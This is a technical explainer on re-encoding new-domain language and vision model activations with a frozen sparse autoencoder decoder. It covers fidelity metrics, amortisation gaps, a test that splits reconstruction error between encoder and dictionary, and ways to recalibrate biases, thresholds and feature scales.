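# Re-encoding new-domain activations with a frozen sparse autoencoder decoder

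## Sparse autoencoders and why one would keep the decoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger network as weighted sums of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers use SAEs to identify which concepts a language or vision model represents on a given input. An SAE trained on general web text often fits chemistry papers or Russian prose less well. The obvious remedy is to train a new SAE, but a more conservative one is to keep the learned directions, which make up the decoder, and change only how the weights are computed.

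A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, it represents each token with a vector called an activation, which usually has several hundred to several thousand entries. In many vision models, image patches serve as the tokens. SAEs are based on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that an activation is roughly a sum of directions, one for each feature present. A feature is an interpretable property of the input, such as "this is a drug name". *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) states the hypothesis formally, with directions that far outnumber the dimensions, are nearly perpendicular to one another, and are active only a few at a time.

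Representing more features than there are dimensions is known as superposition. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more nearly perpendicular ones, and a model can use them all as long as few are active together. Infinitely many combinations of these directions add up to the same activation, so identifying the right one requires assuming sparsity. The number of dimensions needed to do this depends on the method. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) considers a case with a million concepts, 100 of them active. For suitably random directions, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover the active concepts, while a purely linear one needs about 20,000. A typical transformer's width falls between the two.

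### The autoencoder

For an activation $x$ with $d$ entries and a dictionary of $n$ directions, the SAE computes

$$z = s\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

The first equation, the encoder, subtracts a bias $b$, takes $n$ linear readings of the result (the pre-activations) and passes them through a function $s$ that sets most of them to zero. The output is the code $z$. The second equation is the decoder, or dictionary. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is an atom, the direction for one feature, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the active atoms, weighted by the code, plus $b$. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) uses this form. Other SAEs omit the subtraction in the encoder, which makes no real difference because $b_{\text{enc}}$ can absorb it. Freezing the decoder means keeping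 both $W_{\text{dec}}$ and $b$ fixed.

Training minimises the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$, usually with a penalty that pushes the code towards sparsity. Three choices of $s$ are common:

- **ReLU** sets negative pre-activations to zero. It needs a separate sparsity penalty, traditionally on the sum of the coefficients (the L1 norm), and that penalty also shrinks the coefficients that ought to be large.
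- **TopK** keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and zeroes the rest, so it needs no penalty.
- **JumpReLU** keeps a pre-activation unchanged if it exceeds a threshold $\theta_i$, learned separately for each atom, and otherwise zeroes it. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced SAEs of this kind and trained them with a penalty on the number of active atoms itself.

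Suppose the pre-activations are 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −1.0. ReLU keeps the first three. TopK with $k = 2$ keeps the first two, and so does JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.5. If another input gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, TopK still keeps two, but ReLU and JumpReLU keep all four. So a change of domain can change the number of active atoms in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE even when its weights are fixed, and a comparison of reconstruction error has to account for that.

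### Measuring fidelity

L0 is the number of non-zero coefficients per activation, averaged over tokens. For example, if 1,000 tokens have 50,000 non-zero coefficients in total, L0 is 50. More active atoms nearly always give a better reconstruction, so a reconstruction error is hard to interpret without the L0.

Unexplained variance is the mean squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations. A mean squared error of 12 against a variance of 40 gives 0.30, and an SAE that always returned the mean activation would score 1. Some definitions instead use the variance of the error, $\mathrm{Var}(x - \hat{x})$, as the numerator, which ignores any constant offset. A frozen $b$ that is wrong for the new domain could produce such an offset, so the plain squared error is safer. The score also depends on the variance of the new domain. If a narrow domain has a variance of 24 instead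 of 40, the same error of 12 gives 0.50, though the reconstructions are no worse in absolute terms.

Loss recovered measures what the reconstruction does to the language model. One replaces the activations with $\hat{x}$, lets the model carry on, and compares its prediction loss (cross-entropy, CE) with the loss after replacing the activations with zeros:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}(\hat{x}) - \mathrm{CE}(x)}{\mathrm{CE}(0) - \mathrm{CE}(x)}.$$

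In Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda report that replacing activations in GPT-2 XL with their SAE's reconstructions raised the loss from 2.88 to 3.06, while replacing them with zeros raised it above 10. If we take 10 as the loss with zeros, the loss recovered is $1 - 0.18/7.12$, or 97.5%.

A high percentage of recovered loss sounds better than it is. The baseline is the model with its activations zeroed, which performs so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues found that their largest SAE, with 16 million atoms, recovered 98.2% of the loss on GPT-4. Yet GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The increase in loss is therefore worth reporting alongside the percentage.

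### Two jobs in one network

An SAE does two things at once. It learns a dictionary from data, and it finds a sparse code for each activation given that dictionary. The symmetrical look of the equations makes these easy to run together, but Lewis Smith, in the same Google DeepMind update, argues for treating them as separate problems: dictionary learning on one side and sparse approximation on the other. Once training has produced a dictionary, the second problem reads

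$$\min_{z \ge 0}\ \|x - b - W_{\text{dec}}\,z\|^2 \quad \text{subject to at most } k \text{ non-zero entries in } z.$$

Reconstructing an activation from its code $z$ uses only the decoder, so any method that produces a good $z$ will work. It could be the original encoder, a retrained one, or a per-input solver, which is an algorithm that searches for each activation's code afresh. Solving this search problem exactly is NP-hard, but good approximations exist.

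Smith's experiments, which involved no change of domain, suggest that learning a dictionary can be separated from computing codes with it. Smith took dictionaries from several SAEs trained on a one-layer language model, discarded the encoders and computed codes with a solver. The best dictionary came from an SAE that had used about 99 atoms per activation. It remained the best even when the solver could use far fewer atoms, beating dictionaries trained for those lower counts. A random dictionary of the same size did very badly, so the solver alone does not explain the results.

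The encoder is fast because it learns one function that maps every activation to a code, which avoids a separate optimisation for each activation. This is called amortisation, and the resulting loss in code quality is the amortisation gap. We can measure the gap as the encoder's squared reconstruction error minus the lowest squared error that any code could reach with the same dictionary and the same number of active atoms. With synthetic data, where the true codes are known, we can also measure it as a loss of agreement with those codes. The two measures can disagree, because a code that reconstructs the activation better is not necessarily closer to the true code.

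*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that the gap cannot be zero for an encoder of the usual form, a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity, if it has to handle every sufficiently sparse combination of features. An example with three atoms shows the difficulty for ReLU and JumpReLU. Two of the atoms, $d_1$ and $d_2$, are perpendicular, and the third lies between them, $d_3 = 0.6\,d_1 + 0.8\,d_2$. The encoder switches atom 3 on when a linear function of $x$ passes a threshold. Any linear function that increases along $d_3$ must also increase along $d_1$ or $d_2$, because $d_3$ is a positive mixture of them. A large enough multiple of that atom alone will therefore switch on atom 3 by mistake. A solver avoids the mistake because the single correct atom already accounts for the whole activation.

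How much this matters depends on the inputs. O'Neill and colleagues compared ways of computing the codes in a synthetic test with no shift (16 features in 8 dimensions, 3 active at a time), using the true dictionary. An encoder with a hidden layer matched the true codes nearly 10% better than the standard SAE encoder did. Optimising each code individually, starting from the SAE encoder's output, worked best.

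Training can set an encoder's weights and thresholds so that the worst confusions are rare on the training distribution. Those settings may work badly on new inputs, where features appear at new strengths and in new combinations. This is the main theoretical reason to expect that re-encoding could help on a new domain. However, Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested a synthetic shift in which familiar features appeared in combinations withheld from training, and found that replacing the SAE's encoder with a per-input solver barely improved recovery of the true features, because many of the learned atoms pointed in the wrong directions. The amortisation gap is defined relative to a given dictionary, so closing it does not correct errors in the dictionary.

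### What counts as a new domain

Here a new domain means the same model and layer with inputs unlike those in the SAE's training set, such as medical text, code, mathematics, or new kinds of images. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) distinguishes covariate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs, from semantic shift, a change in how labels depend on inputs. Re-encoding deals with covariate shift. The model's weights stay fixed, so any given input produces the same activations as before, and only the mix of inputs changes. Moving to a fine-tuned model or another layer is a different problem, since the useful directions may have changed.

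Reconstruction error increases much more on some real domains than on others. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on educational web text, using activations from layer 24 of the language model Qwen-2.5-7B. Its unexplained variance, converted from the explained variance they report, was 0.281 on general text, 0.307 on United Nations debates, 0.429 on chemistry and 0.545 on Russian. The number of active atoms (L0) stayed between 47 and 57, so it cannot explain much of the variation.

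Medical text is a second real case. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs from scratch on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, using layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2 models. Across the range of L0 the researchers tested, these SAEs explained roughly 15–20% more variance on the medical data than Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of general-purpose SAEs. Full retraining can therefore help on a new domain, but it replaces both the encoder and the dictionary, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain a new encoder alone would have brought.

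### Reasons to freeze the decoder

The most secure reason to keep the decoder is steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its output. Steering with an SAE feature uses only a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. In GPT-2 XL, Conmy and Nanda found a single atom for anger that, for the same damage to the model's predictions, pushed completions towards angry language more effectively than an earlier steering vector built from a pair of contrasting prompts. Their attempt to do the same for weddings was less successful. Freezing the decoder leaves the anger atom unchanged. After full retraining, someone would have to find it again, and the new dictionary might not contain it. Whether the direction has the same effect on new-domain text still needs to be tested.

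Another reason to keep the decoder is to compare domains. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses SAE features as shared coordinates for text and looks for concepts that are more frequent in one dataset than in another. This only makes sense if feature 4,012, for example, is the same direction in both. Retraining breaks the correspondence even when the data do not change. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares pairs of SAEs that differ only in the random seed. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features had a counterpart in the other SAE. For a smaller SAE on Pythia 160M, the figure was 42%.

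Those numbers probably overstate the practical loss. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. They used a smaller dictionary than Paulo and Belrose and a looser test. Paulo and Belrose required encoder and decoder directions to match one to one, while the later study compared only decoder directions and let several atoms share a match. The features that reappeared reliably accounted for most of the reconstruction, and removing the unstable ones did little harm. Both studies stayed on the original training distribution. Training on a new domain changes the data as well as the seed, so there is little reason to expect better agreement.

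Comparing two datasets fairly requires encoding both with the same procedure, as well as freezing the atoms. If general text goes through the old encoder and medical text through a solver, a difference in how often a feature fires may come from the encoding method rather than the text. In Smith's tests, a solver and an encoder sharing one dictionary gave highly correlated values where a feature was strongly present, but barely correlated values where it was weak.

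Keeping the old decoder also avoids forgetting the old domain, provided one keeps the old encoder for general text. When Koriagin and colleagues fine-tuned their whole SAE on the United Nations debates, its unexplained variance there fell from 0.307 to 0.150, but on general text it rose from 0.281 to 0.485, even with more active atoms (81 instead of 50). However, a frozen decoder gives up whatever part of the improvement on the debates came from moving the atoms.

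Finally, existing feature labels might carry over, which would save the effort of relabelling tens of thousands of features. For example, a feature labelled "drug name" might still represent drug names after re-encoding. This is uncertain because people and language models usually write labels from the passages on which a feature fires, and those passages depend on the encoder. Keeping an atom unchanged preserves its direction, but the feature may fire on different passages. A proper test would use the old labels to predict where the new codes are non-zero on new-domain text and count how often the predictions are right.

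## Testing whether the encoder or the dictionary fails on the new domain

When an SAE reconstructs a new domain badly, the encoder may be choosing poor coefficients, the dictionary may lack directions it needs, or both. A new encoder with a frozen decoder can fix only the first problem, so it makes sense to measure how much of the error comes from the current encoder before building a new one. This measurement requires a per-input solver and a small retraining run.

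### What changes with the domain

The simplest change is in the mean activation. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) splits the pre-activation of feature $i$, leaving biases aside, into a fixed part and a signal:

$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu),$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's row of the encoder and $\mu$ is the mean activation. If the fixed part is much larger than the signal, the feature fires on every input or on none. The paper's analysis involves no change of domain, but the algebra carries over. If the new domain has mean $\mu'$, the fixed part moves by $w_i \cdot (\mu' - \mu)$ while the feature's threshold stays where it was. Suppose a feature has a fixed part of −1 and a threshold of 0.5, so that it fires when the signal exceeds 1.5. If the new mean raises the fixed part to 0, a signal of 0.5 is enough,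 and the feature starts firing on weak evidence.

The typical size, or norm, of the activations can change too. Gerasimov and colleagues normalised activations during training and then folded the training mean and standard deviation into the SAE's weights, so their SAEs still use the old domain's statistics on new data. Without biases, a ReLU or TopK encoder would handle larger activations well because all its coefficients would grow in proportion, but biases and JumpReLU thresholds do not grow with the input. Scale does not affect the atoms, so changes in mean and norm mostly impair the encoder, although the decoder's bias $b$ may no longer suit the new mean.

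A change in how often features fire can cause both the encoder and the dictionary to fail. An encoder threshold that suits a feature present on one token in 10,000 may be too strict when the feature appears on one in 50. A feature that was rare in training may also have no atom in the dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built synthetic activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with frequencies varying over several orders of magnitude. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. The experiment did not include a domain shift, but a domain that made the rare features common would expose gaps in the dictionary that hardly affected the score on the training data.

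The encoder and the dictionary can also fail when features fire together in new combinations. In the synthetic shift that Barin-Pacela and colleagues used, training might pair feature 1 with feature 2 and feature 2 with feature 3, while the test pairs 1 with 3. An encoder that has learned to treat signs of feature 2 as evidence for feature 1 can't rely on them in the new pairing. If two features always appear together in fixed proportion during training, the dictionary can reconstruct both with a single atom along their sum, and nothing in training rewards separating them.

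Finally, the new domain may use directions that the dictionary lacks, meaning directions it cannot build from only a few atoms. A dictionary with many more atoms than dimensions usually spans the whole space, so it can build almost any vector if it may use enough atoms.

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies a coarser version of this problem on real shifts. It compares the $r$ directions that carry most of the new activations' squared length with the $r$ leading directions of the decoder. The "faithfulness gap" is the distance between the two subspaces, $\|\Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dec}}\|_F$, where each $\Pi$ is the matrix that projects onto a subspace. The paper proves that using the decoder's subspace instead of the best $r$-dimensional subspace adds a loss that grows with the square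 of the gap. It also reports a measurable change in the activations' geometry on recent web text, financial filings and prompts designed to induce hallucinations.

Their remedy keeps the old codes and alters the decoder, which is the reverse of re-encoding. It works well, but this does not prove that the old atoms were at fault. In one ablation, on GPT-2 with the hallucination prompts, they used a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but reconstructs the output of a layer's feed-forward block from its input. Replacing the model's activations with the unadapted reconstructions changed its loss by 0.0473. Refitting the decoder without first rotating it into the new subspace cut this change to 0.0058, although the faithfulness gap only fell from 7.63 to 5.88. Most of the improvement in loss therefore did not require closing the gap. The refit also recomputes the decoder's bias and can compensate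 for coefficients that are consistently too small, so it can hide an encoder fault as well as a dictionary fault.

### Splitting the error

Let each $E$ be the unexplained variance on the same held-out activations from the new domain, at the same L0. $E_{\text{old}}$ is the error of the old SAE as it stands, and $E_{\text{full}}$ is the error after full retraining. $E_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest error that any code could reach with the old dictionary. Adding and subtracting $E_{\text{best}}$ gives

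$$E_{\text{old}} - E_{\text{full}} = (E_{\text{old}} - E_{\text{best}}) + (E_{\text{best}} - E_{\text{full}}).$$

The first bracket is the old encoder's amortisation gap on the new domain. It cannot be negative, because $E_{\text{best}}$ is the minimum over a set of codes that includes the old encoder's code. A frozen-decoder method can recover at most this gap. The second bracket is the further benefit of replacing the dictionary.

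A new encoder may not recover all of the first bracket either. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier work in which learning to predict sparse codes for a known dictionary required a specialised recurrent network, even when the training targets were codes from a solver.

Finding $E_{\text{best}}$ exactly is NP-hard, so in practice one uses a solver's error, $E_{\text{solver}}$, which is equal or higher. $E_{\text{old}} - E_{\text{solver}}$ is therefore a lower bound on the first bracket, and $E_{\text{solver}} - E_{\text{full}}$ is an upper bound on the second. If the solver's error is clearly lower than the old encoder's, the encoder is at least part of the problem. If it isn't, either the dictionary or the solver may be poor. One way to check the solver is to generate sparse codes, build activations from them with the old dictionary, and see whether the solver gets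 close to zero error on those activations.

The second bracket can be negative because the retrained SAE's encoder is also imperfect. Suppose the best codes would give an error of 0.20 with the old dictionary and 0.18 with the retrained one, but the retrained encoder adds 0.04. Then $E_{\text{full}}$ is 0.22 and the second bracket is −0.02, even though the new dictionary is better. A fair comparison of the two dictionaries requires running the same solver on both.

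### The recovery fraction

A single number summarises how well a frozen-decoder method does:

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{old}} - E_{\text{frozen}}}{E_{\text{old}} - E_{\text{full}}},$$

where $E_{\text{frozen}}$ is the error of the old dictionary with the new way of computing codes. To take an invented example, let the old SAE have an error of 0.30, the frozen-decoder method 0.22 and the fully retrained SAE 0.14. The method removes 0.08 of the 0.16 that retraining removes, so the recovery fraction is one half.

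The ratio is unreliable when its denominator, the improvement from retraining, is small. If the old SAE has an error of 0.300 and the retrained one 0.295, an improvement of 0.005 counts as complete recovery, though it may be noise. A poorly trained comparison SAE also inflates the ratio. Lim and colleagues retrained TopK SAEs from scratch on 100 million tokens for each of three shifts and two language models. In three of the six cases, the retrained SAE disturbed the language model's loss more than the unadapted one did. They didn't measure squared error, so these cases don't directly give negative recovery fractions, but they do show that full retraining doesn't always set an upper limit on performance. It is best to report the three errors next to the ratio, and to leave the ratio out when the denominator is close to zero or negative.

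A fairly high recovery fraction may also owe little to the learned atoms. Korznikov and colleagues froze a decoder at random directions and trained only the encoder, using Gemma-2-2B activations on text from the original training distribution. At an L0 of 160, this explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for a fully trained JumpReLU SAE. Tens of thousands of random directions can therefore be a useful dictionary if the encoder is trained to select among them. Suppose an old SAE leaves 0.50 of the variance unexplained on a new domain, while a random dictionary leaves 0.42 and full retraining leaves 0.15. The random dictionary would then have a recovery fraction of 0.23. A frozen decoder should beat this kind of control by a good margin before its recovery fraction is taken as evidence that the old features are useful on the new domain.

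### Running the test

The test can follow the procedure Barin-Pacela and colleagues used on their synthetic shift. They compared the SAE's encoder, a solver starting from zero on the SAE's dictionary, the same solver starting from the encoder's output, and a solver with the true dictionary. The solver with the true dictionary stayed close to perfect with up to 10,000 concepts, and a classifier trained on its codes was about 97% accurate on the withheld combinations, so the problem was solvable with the right dictionary. Nobody has the true dictionary for a real language model, so a dictionary retrained on the new domain has to take its place.

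1. **Hold out new-domain activations.** Split by document, since neighbouring tokens resemble one another, and keep one part for fitting and another for scoring. Do the same with some general text, which will serve as a baseline.

2. **Match L0.** With a TopK SAE this is automatic. With ReLU or JumpReLU, count the atoms that the old encoder uses on each token and give the solver the same number. Matching only the average would let one method spend its atoms where they help most and deny the other that freedom. Train the comparison SAE to the same average.

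3. **Run the old encoder** on both sets of text.

4. **Run one solver on the old dictionary and on a small retrained one.** Use the same settings for both. If the retrained dictionary has fewer atoms or has seen little data, then a win for it is strong evidence against the old dictionary, while a loss is weak evidence in the old dictionary's favour.

5. **Inspect what the solver leaves over** on the old dictionary, looking for directions that many tokens share.

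The first four steps give a small table. Continuing the invented example, with the solver as the frozen-decoder method, the unexplained variance on the new domain might be:

| Codes from | Old dictionary | Retrained dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| The SAE's own encoder | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| The same solver | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The old encoder causes at least 0.08 of the error. With the same solver, the retrained dictionary's error is 0.10 lower, so the old dictionary is also substantially at fault. Re-encoding will not match retraining here unless a better solver finds much better codes.

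The test includes general text because encoders have an amortisation gap there too. If the solver lowers the error on general text from 0.20 to 0.13, the reduction of 0.07 is almost the same as on the new domain. A solver would still be worth using, but the change of domain would explain very little of the encoder's amortisation gap.

The first thing to check in the residuals is their average. A large average points to the decoder's bias, which is much easier to correct than the atoms. The second is the single scale factor that minimises the error when applied to the reconstructions (after removing $b$). O'Neill and colleagues use a factor of this kind to detect shrunken coefficients. If the factor is far from 1, scale is part of the problem. Once both are corrected, a principal component analysis will show whether a few directions account for much of the remaining error. Reading the passages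 where one of these directions is strongest may reveal a concept from the new domain that has no atom.

A regression gives a more systematic version of this check. If a direction has no atom, the part of the activation along it ends up in the error, and a linear map can predict that part from the activation. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted such maps for public SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, using about 150,000 activations for fitting and 97,000 for testing. Depending on the SAE, the maps predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error, which suggests that SAEs fail to learn large linear subspaces. These figures are for general text, so a high figure on medical or legal text matters only to the extent that it exceeds the general-text figure.

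Using the solver's residuals instead of the old encoder's separates encoder faults from dictionary faults as far as possible. Koriagin and colleagues train a second SAE on the frozen SAE's errors, which they describe as missing domain features. Some of these errors may instead be features that have a good atom in the old dictionary but that the old encoder failed to activate. The second SAE would learn those features too, so its success does not establish that the atoms were missing.

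These comparisons measure reconstruction, which limits what they can establish, because two different sparse codes can produce the same activation. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give the standard condition for ruling this out, which is that no combination of $2k$ or fewer atoms may cancel to zero, where $k$ is the number of active atoms. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries of real SAEs meet this condition.

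### When a few huge activations dominate the score

Some language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions, often the first. They can make almost all the variance lie along one direction, the first principal component (PC1). Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show what this does to unexplained variance. If PC1 holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, then

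$$U_{\text{total}} = w_1\,U_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,U_{\text{content}},$$

where $U_{\text{PC1}}$ and $U_{\text{content}}$ are the unexplained fractions along PC1 and in all the other directions. SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the total is roughly $(1 - w_1)\,U_{\text{content}}$. For SAEs trained on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, the usual score was 99.96% of variance explained. Outside PC1, the same SAEs left 33% of the variance unexplained. Vision models can have the same problem. In DINOv2, an image model from Meta, total unexplained variance was 0.013 and the figure outside PC1 was 0.343. These measurements involve no change of domain.

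The recovery fraction can mislead if methods differ even slightly in how well they reconstruct PC1. If they all reconstruct it equally well, the factor $(1 - w_1)$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. For example, if $w_1 = 0.999$ and the earlier errors of 0.30, 0.22 and 0.14 are now measured outside PC1, the total errors are 0.00030, 0.00022 and 0.00014, and the ratio is still one half. But if the frozen-decoder method misses just 0.01% of the variance along PC1, its total error rises to 0.00032 and the recovery fraction drops to about −0.12, which makes a real improvement in thousands of ordinary features look like a failure.

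Comparing domains is also complicated because $w_1$ depends on the mix of tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first position reduced PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. A domain of short documents has a higher proportion of first tokens, so its total explained variance could look better for that reason alone. Leaving out the first token does not help in every model, since PC1 still held 99.7% of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B.

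The distortion also varies between public SAEs. Delisle and Tan divided the unexplained variance outside PC1 by the total and found median ratios of 1.02–1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs. The ratio was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 for Qwen Scope, the public SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen Scope's developers had removed extreme activations during training. When Delisle and Tan also removed extreme activations from the evaluation, about 0.8% of the total, the ratio fell to about 1.03 in the layers they tested.

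For the domain test, it is safest to estimate PC1 once, on general text, remove it from both the activations and the reconstructions, and calculate every error from what remains. The error along PC1 can go in a separate column. Repeating the principal component analysis on the new domain will show whether that domain has a dominant direction of its own.

### A case where the model changed too

One study of images looks at first like direct evidence on the reuse of SAEs in new domains. *Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift* (2026) concerns CLIP, a model from OpenAI that represents images and captions in a shared space. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that adds small trainable matrices to a model's existing weights. The study compares three configurations:

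- the original CLIP with a general-purpose SAE;
- CLIP after LoRA fine-tuning, with the same SAE;
- CLIP after LoRA fine-tuning, with an SAE trained on the adapted model's activations in the target domain.

The general-purpose SAE became unreliable as the target domain moved away from images like those in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The shift affected classification accuracy after reconstruction, reconstruction error, sparsity, which features the SAE used, and how selectively they responded to particular classes. Retraining the SAE recovered much of the lost fidelity. According to the study, the usual check of a feature, looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, can overrate features that fire broadly under the shift, so it proposes a score that penalises such firing.

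This is good evidence that a general-purpose SAE can fail after adaptation to a real new domain. It is weak evidence about re-encoding because the second and third configurations use a fine-tuned model, so new directions may come from the fine-tuning as well as from the images. Wang, He and Ling found in *From Behavior to Geometry* that LoRA fine-tuning a language model to tell word senses apart produced new directions in its middle layers.

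How well a sparse autoencoder transfers seems to depend a good deal on how much fine-tuning changes the model's activations. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a forum post, tested SAEs from two base models on fine-tuned versions of those models. Performance dropped significantly for a Gemma-2b model tuned for coding but held up reasonably well for a Mistral-7B model tuned for mathematics. The SAEs transferred better when the base and fine-tuned activations were more similar.

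Two additions to the CLIP comparison would separate the causes. Training an SAE on the original CLIP's activations for the target images would isolate the effect of the data. Running a solver with the general-purpose dictionary on activations from both the original and the adapted model would show how much of each loss came from the encoder.

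## Recalibrating or retraining the encoder

The encoder is worth changing if a solver gets a clearly lower error than the old encoder with the same dictionary. The smallest changes adjust a bias, a threshold or a scale. A larger change is to train a new encoder of the same form, and the largest is to replace it with a more powerful network. Most of the evidence on how well these changes work comes from the original training distribution or from synthetic data, so it is better evidence of what each change can do in principle than of how much it helps on a new domain.

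### Re-estimating the bias

When the new domain's activations have a different mean, one can correct the bias $b$ where the encoder subtracts it, where the decoder adds it back, or both.

Subtracting the new mean $\mu'$ instead of $b$ in the encoder leaves the decoder frozen. It returns the constant part of each pre-activation to roughly its old level, so the shift in the mean alone no longer makes features fire. But the code now represents $x - \mu'$ while the decoder still adds $b$, so every reconstruction is off by about $\mu' - b$, and correcting only the encoder can increase the error.

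For the decoder, the best bias for a given set of codes is the average of what the atoms fail to explain:

$$b' = \text{mean}\,(x - W_{\text{dec}}\,z).$$

Using $b'$ lowers the mean squared error by the squared length of the average residual. For example, if the error is 12, the variance is 40 and the average residual has a squared length of 3, the error falls to 9 and the fraction of variance unexplained falls from 0.30 to 0.225. If the encoder also subtracts $b'$, the codes change, so one has to alternate a few times between recomputing the codes and re-estimating $b'$.

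Refitting the bias $b$ means the decoder is no longer strictly frozen, because $b$ is part of it. The atoms don't change, so steering directions stay the same, but the codes can lose information. For example, if a feature for Russian text is active at about the same strength on every token of a Russian corpus, the refitted bias can absorb its whole contribution. Later encoder training may then turn the feature off on the text it describes best, although anyone comparing domains would want to keep it. I would call this variant "frozen atoms with a refitted bias" and report its error alongside the error with the old $b$.

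A change in the size of the activations has a similar remedy. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, convert reconstructions between two datasets by undoing one dataset's normalisation and applying the other's. They normalise with a mean vector and a single scale factor. The same idea lets an old SAE run on new activations. If the old domain has mean $\mu$ and scale $\sigma$, and the new one $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$, the SAE receives

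$$\tilde{x} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}(x - \mu') + \mu,$$

and the inverse formula converts its output back. Because $\sigma/\sigma'$ is one number, every atom keeps its direction. A separate factor for each dimension would tilt the atoms, which amounts to changing the dictionary. The conversion also shifts the effective bias, so the caveat about Russian text applies here too.

### Resetting thresholds or k

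Thresholds fitted on one domain give a slightly different L0 on another. Koriagin and colleagues trained their SAE with BatchTopK, which keeps an average of $k$ atoms per token across a batch, so some tokens can have more than others. After training, they replaced this rule with fixed JumpReLU thresholds, which gave an L0 of 50 on general text. On two real new domains, chemistry and Japanese, the L0 was 47 and 58.

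Multiplying all the thresholds by a common factor can restore the old L0. If the target is 50 million non-zero coefficients on a million tokens and the old thresholds produce 57 million, the factor should be raised until it removes the 7 million that exceed their thresholds by the smallest ratio. A common factor is better than resetting each threshold separately so that every feature fires as often as it used to, which would force a "drug name" feature to fire as rarely on medical records as on web text. With a ReLU encoder, adding a threshold is better than lowering $b_{\text{enc}}$, which would reduce L0 but also shrink the remaining coefficients.

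Resetting L0 makes comparisons fair but doesn't usually improve the codes, because raising the thresholds removes atoms and normally increases the error. The new domain may also have more features per token, in which case the old L0 is the wrong target. With a TopK encoder, the analogous choice is whether to raise $k$, and it makes sense to report the error at both the original and the larger $k$.

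### Shrinkage and per-feature scales

An L1 penalty makes coefficients too small even when the encoder picks the right atoms. Take one atom of length 1 that is present with strength $g$, and let $a$ be the coefficient the SAE assigns. Training minimises

$$(g - a)^2 + \lambda a,$$

which gives $a = g - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 1$, true strengths of 5, 1 and 0.4 become 4.5, 0.5 and 0. Weak features therefore lose the largest share of their strength, and the weakest vanish.

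O'Neill and colleagues credit Wright and Sharkey (2024) with identifying this problem in SAEs. The scale correction also comes from Wright and Sharkey's partial fine-tuning. They inserted one multiplier per feature between the encoder and the decoder, froze most of the trained SAE, and fine-tuned the rest without a sparsity penalty. They tested this on Pythia-70M, a small language model, using the original kind of text. Training only the multipliers cut the squared error by about 6%. Inserting the SAE had increased perplexity, a measure of prediction error, and training the multipliers removed about 16% of that increase. Training the decoder as well raised these figures to about 9% and 24%.

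The multipliers don't change which tokens each feature fires on. They only partly undo shrinkage, because the L1 penalty subtracts a constant while a multiplier rescales. In the example above, restoring the strength of 5 takes a multiplier of 1.11, while restoring the strength of 1 takes a multiplier of 2. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs avoid the L1 penalty, so they should have less shrinkage to correct. The multipliers may still be useful on a new domain, since they can correct any feature whose coefficients are consistently too large or too small.

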